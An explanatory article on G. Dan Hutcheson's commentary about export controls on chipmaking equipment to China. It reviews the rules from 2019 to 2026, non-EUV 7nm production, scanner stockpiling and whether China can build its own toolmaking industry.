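# G. Dan Hutcheson on US export controls on chipmaking equipment to China

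## Who is Dan Hutcheson, and what do the export controls restrict?

G. Dan Hutcheson is an American semiconductor analyst. He is vice chair of TechInsights, a chip research firm, and writes The Chip Insider, a newsletter for senior chip industry executives. Since 2022 he has written several times about export controls on chipmaking equipment, the machines that deposit, pattern, etch and inspect the layers of a chip on a silicon wafer. Under these controls, a company needs a government licence to sell listed machines to China, and officials often refuse to grant one. The United States introduced the current series of controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. The US government says it aims to keep China from making the advanced chips used in weapons, supercomputers and artificial intelligence.

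### A newsletter for equipment executives

Hutcheson came to TechInsights from VLSI Research, a market research company that tracked sales of chipmaking equipment. TechInsights said it bought VLSI Research to bring technical and market analysis closer together. TechInsights also reverse-engineers chips, taking them apart to find out how a manufacturer made them.

*Dan Hutcheson*, a speaker biography from the trade show SEMICON Europa, mentions that SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, gave Hutcheson an award in 2012 for the value of his newsletter and interviews to executives. It also describes his long campaign against predictions that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was about to end. He argued that engineers keep finding ways around obstacles. That argument is relevant to his views on China, where engineers face a different kind of obstacle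 in the export controls.

Hutcheson sent out the first Chip Insider by email on 10 March 1998. In his *25th Anniversary Issue of The Chip Insider* (2023), he recalled that he had planned to use his access to top executives to write what they "wanted to say but could not", including matters that suppliers and their customers could not discuss openly with each other. He gave an example from the first year, during the Asian financial crisis, when middle managers at chip companies were demanding machines for a new, larger wafer, 300mm across, although their companies no longer planned to buy any. By his account, the demands faded after he attacked them in print.

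That access lets him hear early what equipment companies think, but the controls reduce those companies' sales, and their executives are both his sources and his readers. TechInsights sells research to equipment makers and also sells governments analysis for national security and policy work. There is no evidence that either group dictates his opinions. Still, his warnings against controls need more checking because they are what equipment executives would like to hear. His March 2023 prediction that China would fail to build its own chip supply chain did not help those executives, because opponents of the controls often argue that the restrictions push China into building one.

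### How a chip is made, and with whose machines

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a wafer. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film, and a second machine coats the wafer with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. In lithography, the next step, a scanner shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. It repeats the exposure across the wafer until, as ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* describes it, the whole surface holds a grid of patterned chips. Developing then removes part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film left uncovered. Other machines heat the wafer, polish it flat, clean it, and implant charged atoms in the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Inspection tools check for defects and measure whether each layer lines up with the one below. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens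 of times.

Five companies supply much of this equipment. ASML, of the Netherlands, makes lithography scanners. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, make deposition and etching machines. KLA, also American, makes inspection and measurement tools, which the industry calls process control. Tokyo Electron, of Japan, makes machines that coat and develop photoresist, and competes with Applied Materials and Lam in deposition and etching.

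No single country supplies all the equipment needed to make chips. US firms hold majority market shares in deposition, etching, process control, polishing and ion implantation, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. Dutch and Japanese firms together had more than 99 percent of the world market for lithography scanners and steppers in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A fab that loses any one of these steps cannot finish a wafer, so the US, Dutch and Japanese governments each have some power over Chinese production, but none can exercise it fully alone.

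Lithography machines differ mainly in the wavelength of light they use, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older family. Its best machines, immersion scanners, pass 193nm light through a film of water to sharpen the image, and came into commercial use in the mid-2000s. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5nm light. Only ASML sells EUV machines. It spent €6 billion over 17 years developing them, according to *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), a report from ITIF, a US technology policy institute.

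The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing a process node and names it with a length, such as 28nm, 14nm or 7nm. The number once measured a part of the transistor but is now only a label. Smaller numbers mean denser chips.

An immersion scanner cannot print the finest features of a 7nm chip in one exposure. A fab can instead use multiple patterning, which splits the pattern for one layer over several rounds of printing, deposition and etching. Each extra round takes machine time and adds a chance of error, which raises costs and tends to lower yield, the share of working chips on a wafer. The technique also makes a fab without EUV more dependent on etching, deposition and measurement tools, so controls on Lam's products also limit the fab's ability to pattern fine features.

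### The rules from 2019 to 2026

The Dutch government stopped granting licences for EUV scanners bound for China in 2019, after US pressure. ChinaTalk explained that the ban rested on the assumption that nobody could make 7nm chips at production scale without EUV, which would hold China at 10nm. This proved wrong when SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, made 7nm chips with immersion machines, including the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. The ban mattered less for memory chips. DRAM, a computer's working memory, did not yet need EUV, and NAND flash, which stores data with the power off, improves by stacking more layers and does not need EUV at all.

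In 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to cover any company that used US equipment to make chips for Huawei. The rule applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), controls in this period targeted particular actors, mostly through the Entity List, the US list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

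The rules of 7 October 2022 covered a whole country's advanced production. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls set three thresholds for fabs in China:

- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16nm or 14nm and below, if they use non-planar transistors (designs in which the transistor rises from the surface of the silicon);
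- DRAM with a half-pitch, half the spacing between repeated lines, of 18nm or less;
- NAND flash with 128 layers or more.

A supplier needs a licence to sell to a fab working beyond any of these thresholds. Officials apply a presumption of denial if the fab's owner is Chinese and decide case by case if it is a foreign multinational. The rules also require licences for items used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, so they affect the country's toolmakers as well as its fabs.

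In practice there are two kinds of control. CSIS distinguished eleven types of machine useful only for advanced chips from a much longer list of machines used for both old and new nodes. No Chinese-owned fab may buy the first group, but a fab may buy from the second as long as it stays below the thresholds. SMIC's 28nm plants could therefore keep buying general-purpose American tools, while its 14nm plant could not. The second control depends on the seller knowing what the buyer will do with the machine, because the same etcher can be used in either plant.

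From 12 October 2022, the rules also required US persons (citizens, residents and companies) to get a licence to support production at the restricted fabs, even when no American product was involved. This had an immediate effect because chipmaking machines need constant service from their makers. Lam and KLA withdrew American engineers who were supporting equipment at Chinese customers, including Yangtze Memory, China's main NAND producer, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the South China Morning Post.

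The United States had acted alone, and American toolmakers complained that foreign competitors would take the business they had to give up. CSIS thought that acting alone endangered the policy even more than the companies' business. It estimated that China would probably have needed decades to replace the lost American equipment by itself, but that Dutch or Japanese help could have cut this to as little as a year or two. In late January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding but did not publish its terms.

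Japan's rules, which took effect in July 2023, require a licence for 23 types of technology. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* pointed out that they do not single out China as a country of concern. Japan also keeps no equivalent of the Entity List for these goods. The Dutch government announced its measure on 8 March and released the details on 30 June (Cheng, Li and Imadegawa-Bartlett, Nikkei Asia, 2023). ASML would now need licences for its more capable immersion scanners, the Twinscan NXT:2000i and later models, as well as for its EUV machines.

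That left the older immersion machines, which Chinese fabs could still use for multiple patterning. According to *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), the US update of 17 October 2023 was partly meant to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* lists the other changes: more types of equipment, a narrower and clearer limit on US persons, and licence requirements for 21 further countries under US arms embargoes, to block indirect sales. ASML interpreted the new rules as covering certain "mid-critical" immersion systems only at "a limited number of advanced production facilities", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*.

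In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two of those older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for these licenses, Tom's Hardware reported in *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*. The change did not in itself forbid any sale.

The largest expansion since 2022 came on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 more types of equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that feeds data to AI processors. The bureau also added 140 names to the Entity List, including fabs, toolmakers and investment companies. Its stated objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI and to impair an "indigenous semiconductor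 ecosystem". This is roughly what Hutcheson calls an indigenous supply chain, a Chinese chip industry that does not depend on foreign equipment, materials or software.

The package included two new foreign direct product rules. One covers advanced tools going to anyone in China, and the other covers a longer list of tools going to named Chinese companies. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that a machine built anywhere can fall under US law if it contains a single chip made with US equipment, and in 2024 practically every machine did. Exports from countries with equivalent controls are exempt. ASML can therefore ship from the Netherlands under Dutch law, but it could not avoid the restrictions by shipping from Malaysia. South Korea had no equivalent controls, so the American rule applied to its toolmakers even when they exported from home. For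 DUV, the country-wide performance threshold stayed at the level of the NXT:2000i, so some immersion scanners remained legal to sell. According to the regulations, many of the other newly listed tools were added to make multiple patterning more difficult.

The second Trump administration both tightened and loosened controls on chips and design software, but mostly tightened those on equipment. In September 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the standing permission that let the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix receive controlled items at their Chinese plants without individual licences, effective at the end of that year.

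In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters ordering Lam, Applied Materials and KLA to stop selling equipment to several facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, and its subsidiary Huali. Such letters halt sales to a particular customer immediately, without a published rule. Neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US trade sanctions. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that favours stricter controls, cites a March Reuters report that Hua Hong could now make 7nm chips. TrendForce noted that Hua Hong might still find replacements from Chinese or other foreign suppliers. Also in April, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill that names Hua Hong.

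### What Hutcheson has said about the rules

TechInsights reserves full issues of The Chip Insider for subscribers. The public mostly sees summaries with passages cut out, often just before Hutcheson gives his reasons, but the March 2023 anniversary issue was published in full.

His comments from the summer of 2022 concern software, materials and AI chips. The United States had just restricted design software for advanced chips, along with gallium oxide and diamond, two materials for making specialised chips. In *Workforce Development Needs and New Export Controls*, Hutcheson responded that China's own design tools had been "essentially unusable" five years earlier but were now "very competitive". The remark fits the view that China could do without American design software, though he did not say so in the public text.

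On 1 September, news broke that Washington had blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. Hutcheson wrote that month in *Govt Tech Controls & Chip Slowdown* that he did not believe these were isolated events. His explanation is missing. After the gap, he appeals for "a common global position where companies agree to support each other", but says he cannot speak for the industry. He did not say publicly what the position should be.

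He was right about the connection. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the October rules a few weeks later, it presented the AI chip restrictions and the summer's technology controls as parts of the same review of policy towards China. It is impossible to tell whether he also expected controls on equipment to come next. In another issue from the days before the announcement, which TechInsights' *Industry Releases* quotes in part, he argued that governments were trying to "RE-Globalize" the chip industry, not de-globalise it.

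Only a heading is public from TechInsights' coverage of the October 2022 rules. *Semiconductor Week* (2022), dated 28 October, lists an item on "New U.S. restrictions on American semiconductor equipment and citizens", but the public text ends there. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, published a response on the day of the rules, asking the government to apply them "in a targeted way" and together with other countries. No public source shows whether Hutcheson shared that position.

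He turned to equipment directly in early 2023. *Chip War and Upturn Timing*, from 27 January, discusses the possibility of Japan and the Netherlands joining the American restrictions, which he called a significant shift back to an older world order. He also predicted which side Japan would take, but the summary cuts off before naming it. In *Technology Export Controls, Fab utilization and chip inventory*, written while the three governments were still negotiating over tool shipments, he asked whether such controls work and answered that the history since the Second World War "certainly lends reason for caution". He blamed earlier controls for America's loss of "these market strengths", but the passage identifying those strengths is missing. The anniversary issue in March covered China's attempt to build its own supply chain, including equipment.

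Hutcheson appears to have made no public comment on the rules of October 2023 or December 2024. TechInsights' *Biden's Latest Restrictions Against China* discusses whether a separate set of limits on US investment was "A Non-Event". It gives the firm's view and does not attribute that view to Hutcheson.

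## Have the controls stopped China making advanced chips?

In the anniversary issue of March 2023, Hutcheson cited Huawei in answer to people who believed China had an advantage in innovation. He wrote that the company "completely lost its edge" when it lost access to Western production equipment. Huawei designed its own advanced chips, but TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, made them on Western machines until the US rule change of 2020. Huawei then bought Qualcomm processors, which export controls limited to 4G, for its flagship phones, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In *Huawei Strikes Back*, a later Chip Insider issue, Hutcheson wrote that the company fell from second place among smartphone suppliers in 2019 to tenth in 2023.

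The March remark was fair about phones, but it left out SMIC. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* cites a July 2022 Bloomberg report that SMIC was making small numbers of 7nm chips for Bitcoin-mining machines. TechInsights thought at the time that these chips could lead to larger production.

### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023 without disclosing which processor the phone used. Less than a week later, TechInsights had one in its Ottawa laboratory, where its engineers stripped the epoxy from the main processor and found a newly made chip, the Kirin 9000s.

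TechInsights identified SMIC as the manufacturer because features on the die, the piece of silicon itself, matched SMIC's way of making chips. To identify the process node, it measured the spacing of the transistor gates, the fins (the upright ridges of silicon that carry the current) and the lowest layers of metal wiring. The features were finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process and coarser than those of 5nm chips, so TechInsights concluded that it was a 7nm chip. It named the process N+2 because the blocks of logic were shorter and smaller than in SMIC's earlier version, N+1.

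The die measured 107 square millimetres, against 105 for the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei at 5nm. Area alone cannot identify the node, because either process can make a chip of either size. The spacings between the chip's features can identify it, but TechInsights did not publish those values in its announcement. Later analysts have still accepted the 7nm finding.

In Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023), Hutcheson called the chip in Huawei's phone a "slap in the face" to the United States, because its release coincided with a visit to China by Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. He said Raimondo had come to cool things down and the chip's message was "we don't need you". In TechInsights' announcement, he said the chip showed how far China had come without EUV and might lead to even greater restrictions.

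The US tightened its rules about six weeks later, in October 2023, and extended them to older ASML immersion scanners, including the NXT:1980Di, the South China Morning Post reported. Hutcheson's forecast was right, though the timing alone does not show that the phone caused the change.

The "we don't need you" message was much less accurate. SMIC printed the chip on imported immersion scanners, so the phone showed what China could do with Western equipment it still had. Huawei recovered when it found another manufacturer with Western machines, and in that narrow sense the Mate 60 Pro did not contradict Hutcheson's March remark.

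He also put the chip two to two-and-a-half generations behind those of Apple and Samsung. On a podcast that month, Bloomberg Intelligence's *Huawei's Surprise Chip Raises Stakes in Tech Clash* (2023), he said this gap amounted to about four years and that the sanctions were working. He thought their purpose had always been to "keep them a couple of generations behind", not to put Huawei out of business.

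Keeping a fixed lead had once been US policy, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, replaced that goal with "as large of a lead as possible". The rules that followed were meant to stop Chinese production well short of 7nm. Hutcheson was judging the controls by a goal that Washington had abandoned a year earlier. By the newer goal, the appearance of a 7nm chip in a mass-market phone meant that the controls had at least partly failed.

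### Why 7nm is possible without EUV

In *Huawei Strikes Back*, Hutcheson was surprised by the "legions of people" who had thought a 7nm process without EUV was impossible or could not be run economically. "It's absolutely possible!" he wrote. TSMC had already done it with its first 7nm process, which shipped in 2018. On the podcast, Hutcheson said SMIC's chip looked as good as TSMC's had.

The physics comes down to one formula for the finest pattern a scanner can print in a single exposure:

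smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and immersion scanners reach 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else a fab can improve, such as the resist and the shape of the light source. It cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure, and 0.28 is about as low as a fab can get in production. With 193nm light, the smallest half-pitch is therefore 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40nm, so the lines repeat about every 80nm.

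The tightest wiring on a 7nm chip has a pitch, or distance from one line to the next, of about 40nm, which is too fine to print in one exposure. With double patterning, the fab prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. This halves the pitch from 80nm to 40nm. The fab can also deposit a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, leaving two narrower ones. Doing this twice reduces the pitch to 20nm, which is finer than a 7nm chip needs and fine enough for much of a 5nm chip. Under the formula, going below 7nm without EUV is increasingly expensive but not impossible, contrary to CSIS's 2023 claim that the lack of EUV put a "hard stop" on it.

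Printing a layer in more than one exposure can leave its lines out of place, an error engineers call overlay. Suppose a fab wants 20nm lines with 20nm gaps and prints them in two exposures. If the second exposure lands 1.5nm off, the gaps alternate between 18.5nm and 21.5nm, which a chip can usually tolerate. If it lands 5nm off, they alternate between 15nm and 25nm, and some wires may touch or carry signals at the wrong speed.

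Hutcheson warns that a key mistake is "to believe all DUV systems are the same". The public summary leaves out his explanation, but overlay is one reason to take the warning seriously. SemiAnalysis compared Nikon's first DUV machine, released in 1988 and eventually upgraded to an overlay of 100nm, with another DUV machine, ASML's NXT:2100i of 2022, which has an overlay of 1.5nm. The Nikon's error is larger than the whole pattern in the example above. A count of "DUV machines" in China is therefore a poor guide to how many advanced chips the country can make.

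Making advanced chips without EUV also takes more scanner time. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, estimated in April 2026 that a 7nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. A fab without EUV has to print the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. The institute concluded that Chinese fabs need one-and-a-half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. That looks high if the 80 steps include each critical layer only once, because the repeated printing would then add 12 to 36 exposures, or 15 to 45 percent.

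Chips made this way also run slower and use more power, Hutcheson told the podcast. The effect on yield is less certain. From electron microscope images, he guessed that SMIC's yield was around 60 percent, below the 80 percent it would need to be world class. CSIS thought it could be as low as 15 percent. Neither had SMIC's production data, as Hutcheson acknowledged. A standard wafer holds roughly 600 dies the size of the Kirin 9000s, so it would produce about 360 working chips at a 60 percent yield. At 15 percent, it would produce about 90, and each would cost four times as much.

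Hutcheson doubted that cost would stop SMIC from making the chip. He argued that either SMIC was making money on it or the Chinese government did not care whether it was, and that in both cases yields would improve as SMIC made more chips.

### How Chinese fabs kept getting machines

Chinese customers bought most of the equipment legally. In 2024 they spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional investigation published in October 2025. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. It found that the Commerce Department had granted licences to sell equipment to SMIC after putting the company on the Entity List in 2020.

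Chinese fabs bought immersion scanners early, before each new rule could stop them. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), described a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". McGuire, a former White House official who had worked on the controls, told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) that purchases rose from 15–20 machines a year in 2021 and 2022 to about 90 in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute estimated the 2024 figure by multiplying the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped worldwide by China's 70 percent share of sales. *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, cites a similar estimate from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft of up to 90 DUV scanners a year.

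By October 2026 China had 343 immersion machines, including 270 ASML scanners able to make 7nm chips, according to a report covered in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who has worked in lithography for 30 years, estimates that about 350 are in operation. Most of the machines are therefore probably running in fabs, not sitting in storage as "stockpiled" may suggest.

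A separate claim, that Chinese companies hold three years' worth of scanners, spread in September 2026. An article in Taiwan's Liberty Times, *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (自由時報, 2026), attributes it to the Financial Times. The buyers, CXMT and Yangtze Memory, are said to want the machines for their expansion over the next three years. On the same day, Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report on Chinese lithography by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, who cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. This is probably the same report, so the claim appears to have a single origin. Both buyers make memory chips, so the claim is not evidence about SMIC or 7nm processors, but it matters indirectly for AI because AI chips also need advanced memory.

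Some fabs can buy machines for older nodes and use them for newer ones. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis investigation by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), used satellite images to show two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge with an automated track for moving wafers. One fab was on the Entity List and made advanced chips, while the other could import most tools because it officially ran only older processes. The investigation found the same pattern at Pengjin, an unlisted company building a fab across the street from a listed one in Huawei's network. A company can also have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them later.

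A bridge between two buildings shows how little a supplier can know about what happens after delivery, though it does not prove that restricted wafers cross it. Patel and his co-authors estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

American toolmakers could also ship from factories abroad. According to the same investigation, Lam could not export a certain etching chamber from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab, but could legally ship it there from its Malaysian factory, provided no US persons took part. The December 2024 rules were meant to close this route. In 2023 the US government also changed how it calculated half-pitch, which moved CXMT's memory chips from just inside the restrictions to just outside them, although the company had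 not changed its manufacturing process.

Some foreign companies also continued to service equipment in China. The American engineers left in 2022, but McGuire told Congress that Dutch and Japanese companies still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities. ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance but not upgrades that would improve performance beyond narrow limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Chinese engineers have reportedly developed their own upgrades.

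### What China produces now

Estimates of China's advanced chip output differ by more than a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources, who put the current figure for the whole country at fewer than 20,000 wafers and the goal at 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with output. Hua Hong is expected to add only several thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

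Either figure is far too high for SMIC to be making 7nm chips only as a demonstration. In September 2023 Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make them at scale, and CSIS expected production to be unprofitable and unsustainable. Production may still be unprofitable. Patel and his co-authors thought that advanced Chinese fabs would not survive without subsidies, but that the subsidies were tiny compared with what China had spent on steel, solar power and electric cars. This supports Hutcheson's view that the cost would not stop SMIC.

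Progress to smaller nodes has been slower. On the 2023 podcast, Hutcheson expected a Chinese 5nm chip in about two years. SMIC developed a further process, N+3, which SemiAnalysis classed in 2024 as roughly 6nm. But in November 2025, just over two years after the podcast, McGuire testified that China still could not make anything better than 7nm at scale. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20 percent.

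AI chips are harder to make than phone chips because they are much bigger. A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one, so yield falls exponentially with area. Each of the two processor dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, an AI research institute. If Hutcheson's guess of a 60 percent yield was right for the 107-square-millimetre phone chip, the same density of defects would leave only about 4 percent of the 910C's dies free of defects. Real yields would be better, since manufacturers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and SMIC has had three years to improve. But the effect of size on yield explains why success with a phone chip did not bring immediate success with AI chips.

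Huawei's next design, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield in the same calculation to about 15 percent. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably switched to smaller dies to improve yield. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

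Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but most of them used dies that TSMC had made and Huawei had stored, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The 2025 total is therefore weak evidence of SMIC's output. The target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, which the institute expects Chinese fabs to be able to print. At two dies per chip, that would again make 800,000 chips, but with dies from SMIC instead of TSMC. Even at a yield of 15 percent, SMIC would need only a little over 6,000 wafers a month, well within Nikkei's lower estimate.

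### Quantity, cost and loopholes

McGuire concluded that the controls were working, but not well enough. He estimated that China was two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 and three behind in 2025. It was five behind at the most advanced node it could produce without capacity limits. The last figure fits the argument that a country can be able to make 7nm chips but not enough of them. The American Enterprise Institute, though alarmed about loopholes, put China's production at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

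Critics of the loopholes mostly accept that the controls have worked. Patel and his co-authors called them effective and put the gap in advanced logic at about five years. But they object to rules that treat neighbouring fabs as separate customers, and want the government to assume that any machine sold to China can end up in any Chinese fab. McGuire and the American Enterprise Institute want country-wide limits based on what a machine can do.

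Hutcheson disagrees with them about what such limits could achieve. On the podcast he said there was "a certain arrogance" in the West's belief that its rules would stop all progress, because engineers who know that something is possible will manage it with enough talent. That explains well how SMIC learned to use multiple patterning, but not where the scanners came from. McGuire argued that China could not have made advanced chips without the Dutch and Japanese immersion machines that the rules still allowed, and no Chinese fab has shown otherwise at commercial scale. Earlier limits on those machines would probably have held China back more than Hutcheson's remark implies.

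New limits on sales would do less, because hundreds of scanners are already in China. The American Enterprise Institute calculated that the roughly 90 bought in 2024 alone could support several million 7nm wafers a year. This assumes that the machines never stop and make nothing else, so the true number would be lower. But SMIC's estimated capacity is so far below the institute's figure that yields or other equipment probably limit production more than scanners do.

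The argument has therefore moved to servicing. A report covered by TrendForce cited sources who thought that ending ASML's routine maintenance would sharply degrade China's immersion scanners within a year. The MATCH Act, which by November 2026 was part of the Senate's defence bill, would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China, and the Senate version would also ban servicing. @lithos_graphein opposes the servicing ban, predicting that Chinese toolmakers would take over the maintenance and could study the machines and their data. Both predictions could be right, since a ban could reduce China's output of advanced chips in the first year and still help it build its own scanners later.

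## Can China replace foreign chipmaking equipment?

In *Can China build an indigenous Supply Chain?*, Hutcheson recalled that executives at a Dutch technology company asked him in 2015 whether Chinese toolmakers could plausibly become their competitors by 2020 or 2025. He answered that it was possible, "but not in the foreseeable future". He repeated the forecast in that issue, which is undated but probably appeared between March 2023 and mid-2024.

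He based the forecast on other countries' experience. Taiwan and South Korea together produced almost half of the world's chips in 2015, but neither led in equipment. Taiwan had judged it too difficult to try, and South Korea had succeeded only with mature technology. Japan had built up both industries from the late 1970s, when start-ups could still break in, but by the late 1980s the business had become "a big-company game". Hutcheson thought his 2015 answer had, if anything, been too optimistic about China, though he admitted he might have confirmation bias.

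Whether he was right depends on the type of machine. No Chinese company was mass-producing immersion lithography scanners by the end of 2025. But China had a potential challenger to the global leaders in all other steps of chipmaking, according to Nikkei Asia's 2025 article *Can China build its own ASML?*. One of them, Naura, had become the world's sixth-largest chip equipment maker by revenue. Hutcheson did not name the Dutch company. His forecast was right if the company made lithography machines, like ASML, but looks weaker if it made deposition tools, like ASM International.

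### The comparison with Japan

In March 2023, under the heading "Why China will fail", Hutcheson argued that China would fail to build a chip supply chain separate from the West. Japan had started a national chip programme with a heavy focus on lithography in 1975 and led the lithography market by the early 1980s, which he counted as less than ten years. China had been trying for some fifty years, he wrote, and he could not name one area of semiconductors in which it led in technology or market share. He called the "5X" difference in time critical evidence that China would fail.

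The arithmetic is slightly off. He dated China's start to the 1980s, about forty years earlier, so the difference is nearer four times. The serious effort on equipment began later. China set a goal of self-sufficiency in chip technology in 2006 and specific targets for chipmaking machines in 2015, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen. A chip executive quoted by KrASIA said that self-sufficiency had once meant cultivating a few viable chip developers, and that nobody had expected to start from fundamentals, which the executive compared to having to breed cows and grow hay to get a drink of milk.

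Japan's task was also narrower than China's. It took the lead in one kind of machine while it could still buy American parts and sell to American chipmakers. As Hutcheson acknowledged, Japan never had a completely indigenous supply chain, so its speed is weak evidence of how long building one should take. Its example suggests that even a leading chip country may find full independence not worth the cost. Hutcheson made that case more generally in *Chip Wars*, an issue from around autumn 2024, quoting the economist Russ Roberts's line that "self-sufficiency is the road to poverty". But this is an argument about cost, and the Chinese government has shown that it will spend a great deal.

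Another difficulty is that Hutcheson measured leadership, while a fab cut off from foreign suppliers only needs machines that work. Didier Scemama, an analyst at BofA Global Research, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese lithography was "good enough for China", though highly unlikely to compete with ASML's.

Chinese toolmakers' progress under open trade is also a poor guide to their progress under sanctions. When Chinese fabs could buy the best foreign tools, they had little reason to try worse domestic ones, so Chinese toolmakers had few chances to find and fix faults in real production. The controls gave fabs more reason to try domestic tools, and Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC and CXMT kept testing them despite significant yield losses. An engineer at Naura said that chipmakers also gave local toolmakers the data and settings from their foreign machines. But the controls could also slow progress,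 because Chinese toolmakers can no longer legally obtain American components or technical help.

Hutcheson said in 2022 that Chinese design software had become competitive within five years. This does not strictly contradict what he wrote the following March, because a product can be competitive without being a leading one. But it is hard to reconcile with his confidence that China would fail, since an independent supply chain needs only competitive products.

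Software is easier to replace than a machine that depends on near-perfect lenses or mirrors, but Hutcheson may have overrated Chinese design software. In July 2025 the United States lifted restrictions on American design software in exchange for looser Chinese controls on materials such as gallium, according to Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026). China would have had less reason to make that trade if its own software had been good enough for every chip.

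### Central planning and the companies that failed

Hutcheson blamed China's slow progress on central planning. He argued that when people cannot profit from good work, they get ahead by distorting data. They report successes to the planners and hide failures, so small problems grow into big ones. His main example was the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, when farmers melted down their tools to increase iron production. Harvests fell, but the planners had figures showing record crops and kept exporting grain during a famine.

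An executive at a Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that a scanner from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, had stood in a customer's fab for a year and still did not work properly. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects in China are under pressure to show results, and that publicising a prototype can attract funding (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

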